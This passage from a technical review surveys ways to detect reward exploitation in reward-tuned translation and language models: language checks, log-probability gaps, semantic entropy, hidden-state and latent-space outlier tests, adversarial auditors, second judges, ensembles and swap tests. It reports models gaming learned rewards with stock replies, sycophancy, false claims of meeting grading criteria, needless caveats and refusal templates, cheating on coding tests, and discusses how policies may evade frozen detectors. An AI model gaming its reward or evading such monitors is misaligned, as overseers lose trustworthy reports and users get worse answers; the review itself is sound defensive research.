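A language check assumes that the detector is reliable and that each text is in one language. Detectors make some mistakes even on good text. In *Improving Multilingual Translation by Representation and Gradient Regularization*, Yang, Eriguchi and colleagues (2021) ran one on translations out of English. It flagged 1.06% of an ordinary multilingual system's outputs and 0.81% of the human references. A small change in such a rate is therefore weak evidence, but the rise from 8% to 92% in Liu and colleagues' QE-only run is far too large to be explained by detector error.

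General models can also abandon the requested language during tuning, especially in the reasoning they write before an answer. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model to reason about maths in five languages, then tuned it only for correct answers. On a hard maths benchmark, the average share of reasoning steps in the requested language fell from 83% to 1%, while accuracy rose from 21% to 33%. *Beyond English-Centric Training* (2025) reports 99.7% language consistency for a model fine-tuned on Chinese examples and 0.0% for one trained on Chinese by reinforcement learning.

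*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) tracked the process in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The measured rate of language mixing rose from 25% to 100% during GRPO training. Within each group of sampled responses, those that mixed languages earned higher rewards on average than those that did not, so GRPO reinforced the mixing.

The rewards in these studies mostly check whether the final answer is correct, so the language mixing isn't exploitation of a learned reward. It may even improve performance. *Beyond English-Centric Training* found that enforcing one language lowered performance significantly, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found only a slight loss on coding and a negligible one on maths. As in the QE runs, the reward did not depend on the output language, so tuning put no pressure on the model to preserve it. A language check reveals this gap in the reward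 even when the answers are right.

The result of a check depends on which part of the output it covers and which questions the model was given. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that final answers mostly stay in the user's language while the reasoning mixes several, and that harder problems lead to more mixing. A check of only the final answers to easy questions could therefore miss nearly all of the mixing.

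Code and formulas also confuse a language detector, because they look much the same in every language. *Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, removed both before running the detector, then gave a small reward if the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. But a mixture of languages can easily satisfy a detector that assigns one label to a long text. Wang and colleagues print one response in which some lines contain a few Thai words among English and formulas.

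Their remedy was to check every step of the reasoning separately:

consistency = steps in the requested language / steps in any natural language

Suppose 12 of a response's 20 lines contain only formulas, 6 are in Thai and 2 are in English. The check ignores the formulas, so the consistency is 6/8, or 75%. Counting them would give 30%, even though most of the lines with text are in Thai. Using this check while gradually increasing the required share of the requested language raised average consistency to 98%. The share of responses that were both correct and consistent was 32%, compared with 20% for a model tuned with a reward for the language of the whole response.

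The count should also exclude names, titles and quotations, since they can properly stay in another language. For languages with their own script, checking the characters is simpler and works even on a single word. This check can't distinguish Spanish from Portuguese, and it will flag an English brand name in a Thai sentence.

### Other instructions that a rule can check

A program can verify whether a reply follows many kinds of instruction, such as "Answer in Thai", a word limit, a required number of items, a banned word or a valid file format. If the trained model fails to follow an instruction more often than the reference model does, that is good evidence that the reward does not account for it. Checking such instructions is the best general counterpart to the off-target check, because it compares the reply with something the user requested.

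Automatic checks cover a limited range of tasks. Karouzos and colleagues list six of their 15 tasks as having verifiable answers. Five of those are maths or coding problems, where a program checks the solution. Only the sixth, IFEval, consists of instructions about the form of the reply. Summaries, stories and answers on contested topics had no such check. The same difficulty arises with everyday requests, although benchmarks don't mirror them. If someone asks for a 200-word letter in Spanish to a landlord, a rule can check the length and the language but not whether the letter is persuasive or legally sound.

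A rule loses some of its value as a check once developers add it to the reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) multiplies a score for similarity in meaning by 1.5 and adds 1 point if the text is in a consistent script. The paper calls this a hard constraint, but a mixed-language reply with a similarity of 1 would earn 1.5, more than the 1.45 for a consistent reply with a similarity of 0.3. He and colleagues avoided that problem by rejecting every flagged output. Even then, the model can learn to satisfy the detector instead of the instruction, so a later check should use a different detector or examine smaller pieces of text.

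## Which checks on confidence and internal signals carry over

A persuasive wrong answer can have a normal length, the right language and no repeated wording, so checks on the text alone will miss it. In ordinary translation systems, signals from inside the model often reveal faults that don't show in the text. In Guerreiro and colleagues' German–English comparison, low sequence log-probability was the best reference-free detector. It works because most hallucinations are accidents in which the model has no good continuation for the source, and the tokens it produces tend to have low probability.

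Tuning on a learned reward undermines this signal, because an exploitative output can end up with a higher probability than a correct one.

### How confidence reverses

Suppose a correct answer and a stock reply each have 20 tokens. Before tuning, the model gives every token of the correct answer a probability of 0.7. The stock reply starts with a word the model would rarely choose, at 0.002, and each later token has a probability of 0.5. Tuning raises the first word of the stock reply to 0.9 and its later tokens to 0.99. The first word of the correct answer drops to 0.05, and the rest of that answer stays the same. The sequence log-probabilities are then:

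| Output | Reference model | Policy | Policy minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | −0.36 | −0.49 | −0.13 |
| Stock reply | −0.97 | −0.01 | +0.95 |

A detector that flags anything below −0.8 would catch the stock reply under the reference model, but under the policy the stock reply looks like the safer of the two. Translation research had already found milder cases of this, such as confident copying under wide beams and confident repetitions in Nepali data.

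There is good evidence that exploitative outputs can become a policy's usual outputs. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model tuned on science questions, with a language model grading each answer against a list of criteria. The policy learned to state that its answer met the criteria without providing the required content. By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of its responses, compared with 1.7% for a model that started from a different kind of training. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses with instructions to give no credit for such statements, the policy's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Such text had become typical of the policy, although any one wording of it may still be improbable.

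Tuning raises confidence more generally. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that, before tuning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave correct maths solutions higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. After GRPO, both were higher than before. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and its accuracy. This error exceeded 0.3 in every base model tested, mostly because of overconfidence, which reinforcement learning made worse.

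Both studies used rewards that a program can verify, so they do not show what happens when a model exploits a learned reward. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) comes closer, reporting that tuning a model towards sycophancy damaged its calibration. The full reversal, in which exploitative outputs are more probable than correct ones, is still partly an inference. It is almost unavoidable for a stock reply that dominates the output, but much less certain for an exploit that can be worded in thousands of ways.

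Developers could try to repair a model's confidence by including it in the reward. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* proposes a penalty equal to the distance between the model's confidence p and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. But this penalty encourages overconfidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the average penalty is 0.42 for stating p = 0.7 and only 0.30 for stating p = 1. Squaring the distance fixes this by changing the average penalties to 0.21 and 0.30. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that badly designed rewards for stated confidence led to a new kind of reward exploitation, with accuracy suffering mostly on harder questions. Rewarded confidence is therefore a weak basis for a detector unless developers chose the reward carefully.

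### Scoring with the reference model

In the example above, the reference model still gives the stock reply a low score, so using it to score the policy's outputs would restore the signal. This check should work for exploits that were improbable before tuning, but it has three weaknesses, all inferred from how the score works.

Averaging over tokens hides a single unlikely choice in a long text. If the same rare first word is followed by 199 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, the average log-probability is −0.39, close to the −0.36 for the correct answer.

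The model could already produce many exploits fairly easily before tuning, such as the hotel reviews that BLEURT rewarded. Tuning may first find the exploits that are most probable under the reference model.

The reference model will also penalise harmless changes of style. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a second model's entropy measures that model's uncertainty, which can mislead if the two models differ in knowledge, style or architecture. A reference model shares the policy's architecture and most of its knowledge, but style is one of the main things tuning changes.

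The gap between the two models' log-probabilities avoids the first two weaknesses if one adds it up over all tokens instead of averaging. A long text with a rare opening keeps its large total gap, and text that was already easy still shows a gap if tuning made it easier. In logarithms, the first section's formula for the best trade-off between reward and KL penalty becomes

log P_policy(y | x) − log P_reference(y | x) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

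where Z(x) is the same for every answer to prompt x. The gap therefore ranks the answers to a prompt by their reward. In the whisky example, with β = 0.5, the gap is +4.2 for the translation with invented advice, +2.1 for the German one and −1.3 for the correct one.

The gap's main limit follows from the same formula. The gap is large for anything the reward favoured, including real improvements. If the correct translation had earned the highest reward, it would have had the largest gap.

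Experiments with the KL penalty, which penalizes the gap, are consistent with this. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, compared versions of Llama-2-7B tuned with and without the penalty against a common opponent, with GPT-4 as the judge. On prompts about harmful requests, where exploitation was more common, the model tuned without the penalty won 8% of comparisons and lost 64%, while the model tuned with it won 28% and lost 35%. On ordinary requests for help, the penalty made the tuned model slightly worse. Limiting the gap evidently suppressed some exploitation on the harmful prompts and some improvement on the ordinary ones.

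A better model can also be further from its reference model. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tuned LLaMA3-8B with a reward model that they updated during the run. The policy moved further from the reference model than it did with a fixed reward model, but its win rate on a chat benchmark was also higher, at 38.2% compared with 30.2% for the fixed reward model.

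*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used the learned reward itself to tell exploitative outputs from others, with an AUC between 0.68 and 0.72 for three kinds of exploit. The gap should rank answers to the same prompt much as the reward does, so it would probably perform about as well. That is too weak to judge a single output, but good enough to choose which outputs to read first. The gap for each token can also show which phrase has become more likely through tuning.

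### Disagreement among samples

Dropout disagreement, one of the better translation detectors, compares the words of a translation with those of ten alternatives. General models can express the same answer in many ways, so researchers compare meanings instead. Semantic entropy, as *HalluScan* (2026) sets it out, works as follows:

1. Sample K answers to the same prompt.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if an entailment model finds that each follows from the other.
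3. With pₖ as the share of answers in cluster k, compute −Σ pₖ log pₖ.

The entropy of ten answers is 0 if they all mean the same thing and 1.03 if they split by meaning into clusters of five, three and two. High entropy suggests confabulation, a made-up answer that could easily have come out differently. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes confabulations as only a subset of language models' false statements, so even in an untuned model the measure does not cover consistent errors.

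*HalluScan* treats low entropy as a sign that an answer is grounded in fact, but tuning can break that link. When Zhao and colleagues' policy collapsed into empty openers, ten samples of "Thought process:" would have had an entropy of 0. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a milder case, in which nearly all of a small tuned Qwen model's responses began with "Unfortunately", usually followed by a phrase such as "I must inform you". Many of these responses were truthful, so a shared template does not show that the content is wrong. Huang and colleagues observed that a policy's answers to the same prompt become more alike late in tuning. Agreement among samples is therefore poor evidence of quality when a model has converged on an exploit.

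Long answers cause a different problem because two of them rarely entail each other in full, so almost every answer, good or bad, would form its own cluster. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version for single claims, which labels 25 further answers to the same prompt as supporting the claim, contradicting it or neutral, and computes the entropy of the labels. This version could miss an invented statistic. If none of the 25 answers mentions the statistic, every label is neutral and the entropy is 0, the same as if all 25 had supported it. Counting the answers that support the claim would separate these cases.

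Sampling from the reference model might help here too. A checker could draw ten answers from it and count how many agree with the policy's answer. A stock reply or an invented statistic would match few of them. But the count would also be low if the policy has learned to answer a question correctly and the reference model gets it wrong. This proposal is inference, and a checker should first try it on questions with known answers.

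Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) report in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the entropy from the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes for each token, so that one answer is enough. A probe trained before tuning may not stay accurate afterwards. Huang and colleagues passed the same prompt and response through a policy at four points in its training and found that the hidden states had changed noticeably. Even a probe that remained accurate would predict only semantic entropy, so it would share the weaknesses described above.

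### Dependence on the prompt

The source contribution measure that Dale and colleagues tested was excellent at detecting fully detached translations. It may retain its reliability after tuning better than confidence does. A model can write a universal output without using the source, so the hotel review from the BLEURT run should have a low source contribution even though the policy gave it a high probability. This is an inference, and Xu and colleagues found that provoked hallucinations drew slightly more on the source, which is a reason for caution.

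For general models, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, used a measure called contextual dependency strength. It relies on perplexity, which is e raised to the power of minus the sequence log-probability, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing:

dependence = perplexity of the response without its prompt − perplexity with its prompt

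Suppose a useful answer has a perplexity of 12 without the prompt and 3 with it, so its dependence is 9. A stock reply might have perplexities of 1.2 and 1.1, for a dependence of 0.1. Low dependence reveals the fault in the stock reply despite the policy's high confidence in it, because that confidence is about as high without the prompt.

A policy that has become confident about everything will have perplexities close to 1 both with and without the prompt, so the differences between them will be small. Computing both perplexities with the reference model would avoid this. Removing the prompt also creates an unusual input, so replacing it with an unrelated prompt may be a fairer comparison. Both suggestions are untested.

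A check for low prompt dependence can catch stock replies, but not exploits that use the prompt. Flattery, for example, depends heavily on the user's opinion. The persuasive wrong answers in Wen and colleagues' experiment contained selective quotes from the passage in the prompt, so their dependence was probably high. A legitimate refusal may also have low dependence, because the same wording suits many requests.

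### Hidden states and the apology collapse

Several recent detectors were designed for reward-tuned models from the start. Huang and colleagues' work began with a failed training run. The reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies, so the policy apologised more and more until the run collapsed.

To see whether exploitative responses differ from normal ones inside the model, the researchers sorted 8 exploitative and 8 normal responses by hand for each of 100 prompts. They passed every response through LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, averaged the last layer's hidden states over each response's tokens, and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.67 between two exploitative responses, 0.75 between two normal ones, and 0.45 between an exploitative response and a normal one.

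The two groups clearly differ, but these averages don't measure a detector's accuracy. The hidden states may only reflect visible features such as an apology or unusual length, which a word search could find with less computation. Comparing exploitative apologies with appropriate ones would be a harder test. A classifier on internal signals can also fail completely. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) tracked a run in which exploitation gradually took over, and a plain linear classifier stayed near 50% throughout. The paper's own detector uses gradients, the signals by which training changes the model's parameters.

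Huang and colleagues used the policy's hidden states to improve the reward model instead of flagging outputs. Their method, R2M, feeds these states into the reward model and keeps updating a small part of that model during tuning. Accuracy on held-out human preferences rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. However, each update uses the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in a group as its examples of good and bad, so if an apology already had the highest score, the update could strengthen the error.

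### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

InfoRM is a reward model with an information bottleneck. Its training rewards it for predicting human preferences and penalises it for keeping any other information about the text. The result is a compact internal description of each response, called a latent representation. Miao, Ding and colleagues found that exploitative responses lie far from ordinary ones in this space, and they built a statistical test on that:

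1. Compute the latent representations of many responses from the reference model, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.
2. For each response s of the tuned model, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).
3. Use the chi-squared distribution to find how rarely an ordinary response would be that far out, and flag the response if the probability is below 0.01.
4. Report the share of responses flagged.

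Mahalanobis distance measures how far a response deviates in each direction relative to the normal spread in that direction. A shift of 0.5 is extreme if ordinary responses vary by 0.1, but trivial if they vary by 2. This scaling matters because neither ordinary distance nor cosine similarity clearly separated the exploitative responses from ordinary ones.

The evaluation covered four language models and 15 datasets. The share of responses the method flagged stayed low early in training, then rose sharply when exploitation began. GPT-4 had identified the exploitative responses using a list of known types: excessive caution, off-target answers, and verbose or repetitive text. The method needs no examples of exploits, so it could in principle find new types, but this evaluation can't show that it does.

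The detection method depends on the reward model having a bottleneck. In the latent space of a standard reward model, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably indicate exploitation. The original paper, *InfoRM* (2024), says its method is incompatible with reward models that lack a bottleneck. However, the model being checked need not have been tuned with InfoRM. Miao, Ding and colleagues also used InfoRM to examine models tuned on a standard reward model, so a checker could train an InfoRM model after tuning and apply it to finished text.

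The threshold of 0.01 should flag 1% of ordinary responses, but the real rate may be higher because the researchers removed extreme reference responses to make the distribution closer to normal. A checker should measure the false alarm rate on fresh responses from the reference model.

### Energy loss in the final layer

Miao, Zhang and colleagues looked inside the policy itself. The energy of a hidden state is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the energy loss of a layer is

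ΔE = energy of the layer's input − energy of its output

averaged over the tokens of a response. If the input is (3, −2, 1) and the output is (1, −1, 0.5), the loss is 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

Energy loss in the final layer rose gradually as tuning continued. Responses that GPT-4 identified as exploitative had larger increases than normal ones, and people agreed with GPT-4's labels more than 95% of the time. The pattern appeared in four models, on both dialogue and summarisation, but was less consistent in other layers. In three models, responses with excessive energy loss also depended less on their prompts. This supports prompt dependence as a signal only indirectly, because it links exploitation to dependence through energy loss.

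The study also offers a theorem, which gives the detector less support than it seems to. Let I be the mutual information between prompt and response, which measures how much the response depends on the prompt. The theorem states that

I ≤ average of (ΔE + α)² / (2σ²) + constant

where α is the average output energy minus the average input energy, and σ is a positive constant. If both averages cover the same responses, α is simply minus the mean energy loss. The bound then depends on how much energy loss varies between responses, and a uniform rise would not change it. The researchers themselves note that beyond a threshold, a higher energy loss raises the bound instead of lowering it. The case for energy loss as a detector therefore rests on the experiments.

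### Adversarial reward auditing

Exploitative and good responses can receive the same reward but have different representations inside the reward model. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train a classifier, the auditor, to distinguish the two using the reward model's last hidden layer. The auditor's examples of exploitation come from a second language model, the hacker, which is rewarded during training for scoring high on the reward model and for evading the auditor.

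Some of the hacker's high-scoring responses are good, so the method selects suspicious ones. For each prompt it has a response that people preferred and one they rejected, and it computes

suspicion = (1 − C) · G

G is how far the hacker's reward exceeds the preferred response's reward, divided by the difference in reward between the preferred and rejected responses. C measures whether the hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. If the rejected, preferred and hacker responses have rewards of 1, 3 and 5, G is 1, and if C is 0.2, the suspicion is 0.8.

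The researchers tested the auditor on 500 genuine and 500 exploitative responses, all with high rewards:

| Scorer | Average for genuine responses | Average for exploitative responses |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The auditor's AUC averaged 0.82 across sycophancy, excessive length and cheating on coding tests. The paper also reports that it misclassified only 4% to 9% of responses. Those error rates imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so the two results probably come from different test sets. Even if the auditor misclassified only 7% of exploitative outputs and 7% of the rest, just 12% or so of its flags would be correct when 1% of outputs were exploitative.

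This study directly tested whether an auditor transfers to other kinds of exploit. An auditor trained on either sycophancy or length had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77 on the other. Transfer to or from coding tests was much weaker, at 0.55 to 0.62. So the auditor may detect related exploits, but it can't serve as a general exploit detector.

Beigi and colleagues also state that the auditor can miss faults that match the local preference direction or come from errors in the preference data. This is a serious gap in detecting persuasive wrong answers, because if human raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, an auditor trained on their choices may classify the wrong answer as genuine.

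### Recovering the reward from the outputs

IR3 estimates the gap between the tuned model and the reference model from samples, without access to either model's probabilities. It trains a new network to pick out the tuned model's answer from five answers to the same prompt, the other four of which come from the reference model. The network's score approximates the gap, and therefore the reward that tuning optimized. Across five known reward models, the rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was 0.81 to 0.89.

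The next stage separates good reasons for a high score from bad ones. A sparse autoencoder splits the recovered reward into features, each of which adds to or subtracts from the score. IR3 takes 100 to 500 labelled exploitative outputs and looks for features that raise their scores by unusually large amounts. The detector adds up the contributions of those features alone. The features included restatement, needless caveats and padded lists for responses with a length bias, and refusal templates and hedging for overcautious responses.

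| Kind of exploit | Learned reward | Simple rule for known exploits | IR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic overoptimisation | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Excessive length | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Excessive caution | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

These AUCs suggest that the gap already contains much of the information, but that using it requires knowing which parts of the reward are bad. A simple rule worked fairly well for length and poorly for the other exploits. According to the abstract, precision is above 90%, but the area under the precision–recall curve, roughly the average precision across all levels of recall, was 0.78 to 0.84, so high precision is possible only by missing some exploits.

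### Access, unfamiliar exploits and tuning pressure

| Detector | Access needed | Evidence on unfamiliar exploits | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2M hidden states | the policy's hidden states, labelled examples | none in the similarity comparison | added to the reward model's input |
| InfoRM outlier test | outputs of both models, a reward model with a bottleneck | needs no labelled exploits, but the evaluation used known types | penalty on distance |
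| Energy loss | hidden states of both models | needs no labelled exploits, but the evaluation used known types | penalty on changes in energy loss |
| Adversarial auditing | hidden states of the reward model | moderate transfer between sycophancy and length, weak transfer for coding tests | reduces the reward of suspicious outputs |
| IR3 | outputs of both models, 100 to 500 labelled exploits | Beigi and colleagues expect limited use on unanticipated exploits | penalty on exploit features |

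All five studies also use their signals in training, which can reward the policy for changing the signal without improving its answers. GPT-4 preferred Llama3-8B's answers after tuning with the energy loss penalty in 68% of comparisons on a general benchmark, and its answers after tuning without the penalty in 12%. Adding the distance penalty to InfoRM also improved the judged quality of the answers. Llama-3.1-8B's sycophancy rate rose from 34.1% before tuning to 67.6% after tuning without the auditor, but only to 36.4% with it. These results are encouraging so far, because the outside measures would probably not have improved so much if the policies had only learned to evade the detectors.

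With longer or stronger tuning, the policy could still find a weakness in the auditor. The auditor trains against an evasive opponent, but the researchers freeze it before the main tuning run. They criticise retrained reward models as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, and the same objection applies to a frozen auditor. IR3 avoids this problem when used only after training, but it would need refitting after each new round of tuning.

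Before choosing a detector, a checker should ask the developers which signals they used in tuning. If they penalised distance in InfoRM's latent space, the penalty was meant to reduce outliers, so a low share of them is only weak evidence that the answers are good.

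## Which checks with a second scorer carry over

When a tuned model becomes confident in its exploits, its internal signals become less useful. A second scorer avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on those signals. The main check scores the same outputs with the reward and with a judge that played no part in tuning, and tracks both scores as tuning continues. If the reward keeps rising while the judge's score falls, exploitation is a likely explanation. The check works the same way for general models, as in Gao and colleagues' comparison of proxy and gold rewards, but the result depends heavily on the judge.

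One of Yan and colleagues' runs shows how heavily. They tuned an English-to-German model on UniTE, a learned metric that shares its pre-trained model with COMET. At the point where the reward peaked, the metrics had changed as follows:

| Metric | Change |
|---|---|
| UniTE with source and reference (the reward) | +21.7% |
| UniTE with reference only | +22.0% |
| BLEURT | −2.4% |
| COMET | −4.3% |
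| BERTScore | −15.3% |
| BLEU | −39.1% |

The metrics use different scales, so the sizes of their changes are only roughly comparable. Still, a developer would have called this run a success after checking it with the other version of UniTE, but a failure after checking it with BLEU. Nobody rated these translations by hand, so we don't know which verdict was right. BLEU can fall while translations improve, so a gap between the reward and the second scorer doesn't prove exploitation, but it is a reason to read the outputs.

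### What makes a judge independent

Scorers can have the same blind spots because they share a pre-trained model, human ratings or inputs. Yan and colleagues found that metrics with the same pre-trained model moved together most closely during tuning. For translation out of English, the correlation between BLEURT and BERTScore, both based on BERT, was 0.82. But even with this shared model, BERTScore collapsed when tuning on BLEURT led the translation model to produce hotel reviews, so checking BERTScore would have exposed the exploit.

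He and colleagues use shared ratings to explain the run in which COMET rose by 2.4 points while BLEURT fell by 18.0. Most open QE models and metrics are trained on ratings collected at WMT, the main machine translation conference, so optimising one can unintentionally optimise another. Shared ratings can't be the full explanation, because BLEURT was also trained on WMT ratings. The inputs probably matter as well. BLEURT compares the output only with a reference in the requested language, while COMET also compares it with the source, so the right meaning in the wrong language can still earn some credit.

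A second scorer can also provide an independent check on one kind of fault but be useless for another. Liu and colleagues scored faulty translations of their gymnastics sentence with MetricX, which was their reward, and with xCOMET. Higher scores are better on both scales.

| Output when the request was for Chinese | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese translation written twice | −2.91 | 89.97 |
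| Korean translation | −2.36 | 97.90 |
| Chinese with an invented clause | −2.05 | 81.06 |

xCOMET would expose the invented clause, which MetricX scores best of the three. It would not expose the Korean answer, which it scores highest. For this reason, Liu and colleagues gave wrong-language outputs the minimum score when they used learned metrics to evaluate their models.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues isolated the effect of pre-training in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pre-trained five versions of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. At the largest size, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

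The reward models disagreed much more when used to select outputs. Two reward models with different pre-training picked different summaries from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. A reward model with the same pre-training as the selecting model overrated its picks, while models with different pre-training scored them significantly lower. Fine-tuning the same base model again with a new seed therefore doesn't produce an independent scorer.

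It also matters whether the second scorer was trained on the same preference data as the first. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the tuned policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preferences, and with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on them. They detected more exploitation with PaLM 2.

### Metric interference

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term "metric interference" for cases where developers use the same metric, or a related one, both to improve a system and to evaluate it. Interference doesn't require tuning on a reward. In one experiment, they generated 20 candidate translations for each sentence and picked one by minimum Bayes risk decoding, the consensus rule from the section on fault types. The scores for English to Chinese were:

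| Metric used to choose | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (most probable token each time) | 43.2 | 87.2 | 72.9 | 81.2 |
| chrF | 43.5 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 81.2 |
| COMET | 39.8 | 88.4 | 72.6 | 82.0 |
| BLEURT | 38.9 | 87.1 | 74.3 | 81.7 |

Each metric gives higher scores to the system it helped to build. CometKiwi also scores both systems that used a learned metric above the original, so it would be a poor choice for comparing either of them with the original.

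When COMET was used to choose the outputs, COMET and chrF moved in opposite directions for about a third of sentences and in the same direction for most of the rest. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points. An earlier conversion from metric scores to human preferences would equate such a gain with people preferring the new system 95% of the time, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes no interference. Averages hide these differences between sentences, so a checker should read individual outputs, starting with those where the reward rose and the judge's score fell.

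Interference was weaker when metrics only filtered the training data. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model on 80,000 sentence pairs from a pool of 10 million. Choosing the pairs with CometKiwi instead of at random improved scores on every metric, including BLEU, which rose from 21.7 to 26.2 for English to Chinese. Each metric still tended to give better scores to the model trained on the pairs it had selected.

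Their correction, MINTADJUST, estimates what the interfering metric would have scored without interference. It works as follows:

1. Take translations from a system that did not use the metric, and score them with the metric and with several others.
2. Train a regression model to predict the metric's score from the other scores.
3. Apply the regression to the system under test, and use the prediction in place of the metric's own score.

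To test it, they used a system that had chosen its outputs with COMET and that ranked first on automatic metrics in all 11 language pairs of the WMT24 competition, but not with human judges. For each pair of systems, they computed

agreement = 1 − |p_human − p_metric|

where the two p-values measure how strongly the human ratings and the metric favour one system over the other. Against other strong systems, average agreement was 0.685 for the corrected scores, 0.678 for plain COMET and 0.648 for the competition's own combination of metrics. When weaker systems were included, the correction made practically no difference (0.828 both with and without it).

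ChrF, the metric least related to COMET, agreed least with human judgments, at 0.456 among strong systems. A second scorer has to be accurate as well as independent. Word or character matching can't reliably rank good translations, but it is more useful for detecting a collapse.

The same regression could help with a general model. A checker could use the reference model's answers to learn to predict the reward from other judges' scores, then look for answers from the tuned model whose reward is much higher than predicted. Nobody seems to have tested this method on reward tuning, and it would miss an exploit that raises all the scores together.

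### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines several reward models, usually by averaging their scores. If three models give a bad answer scores of 3, −1 and −1, the average is only 0.33. If all three share the first model's flaw and give the answer a 3, the average is still 3.

Scores from different reward models must be comparable before they can be combined. Bradley–Terry training uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the training loss. If the constants differ between models, a median or minimum across them is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a small penalty that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

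They then used reward models to choose the best of several summaries. The chosen summaries beat the untuned model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five that shared their pre-training, and 90.0% with an ensemble of five that were pre-trained separately. These percentages come from the larger T5 judge, which was trained on the same preferences, so they may be too high. In reinforcement learning, ensembles of separately pre-trained models also led to the fewest cases where the judge's score fell as the reward rose.

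Some exploits survived even in these ensembles:

- Assistant models learned to answer in lists. In the human preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists, but the share rose to about 50% after tuning on the ensemble, and after tuning on three of its five members.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied much more of the original post. The longest sequence of characters they shared with the post, allowing gaps, also doubled.
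- News summaries tuned for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers. A summary that says less has fewer chances to contradict the article.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members of an ensemble disagree mainly about borderline answers. They can all make the same mistake on answers far from their training data, and tuning moves the policy toward such answers. Agreement within an ensemble is therefore weak evidence of quality, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

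Later ensembles need less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that share one network with several output layers, add small trainable modules to a common model, or average the parameters of several reward models. According to Eisenstein and colleagues' results, however, sharing a pre-trained model loses the variety that helped most.

### The swap test

The swap test pairs an output with an unrelated prompt, source or reference and scores it again. A good output should lose most of its score. If the score stays high, the scorer is rewarding something that doesn't depend on the task.

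The hotel review from the BLEURT run fails clearly. It scored between 0.83 and 0.90 against the three unrelated references described earlier. Tuning had raised the average BLEURT score by 15%, so if the tuned model's outputs averaged about 0.87, the untuned model's translations averaged about 0.76. The review would then outscore a typical real translation even against an unrelated reference.

For a general model, simply measuring the drop in score can mislead, because of the arbitrary constant for each prompt. Suppose a reward model adds 3 points to every answer to prompt A and nothing to answers to prompt B. An answer that scores 5 under A and 2 under B appears to depend on its prompt, although the constant accounts for the whole drop. Comparing answers under the same prompt removes the constant:

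1. Take an answer y that the tuned model gave to one prompt, and choose other prompts x₁ … xₙ on unrelated subjects.
2. Have the reference model answer each of those prompts, giving z₁ … zₙ.
3. Count how often r(xⱼ, y) is at least as high as r(xⱼ, zⱼ).

An ordinary answer should almost never win when paired with a different prompt, while a universal output should win often. The comparison answers should come from the reference model because a collapsed policy might give the same reply to every prompt, making every comparison a tie. Prompts that call for a refusal again need a separate test.

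Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, propose similar substitutions for studying reward models: wrong prompts, one generic instruction and three paraphrases of the original prompt. The paraphrases are a good control because a score that falls sharply when the prompt is paraphrased depends more on wording than on content.

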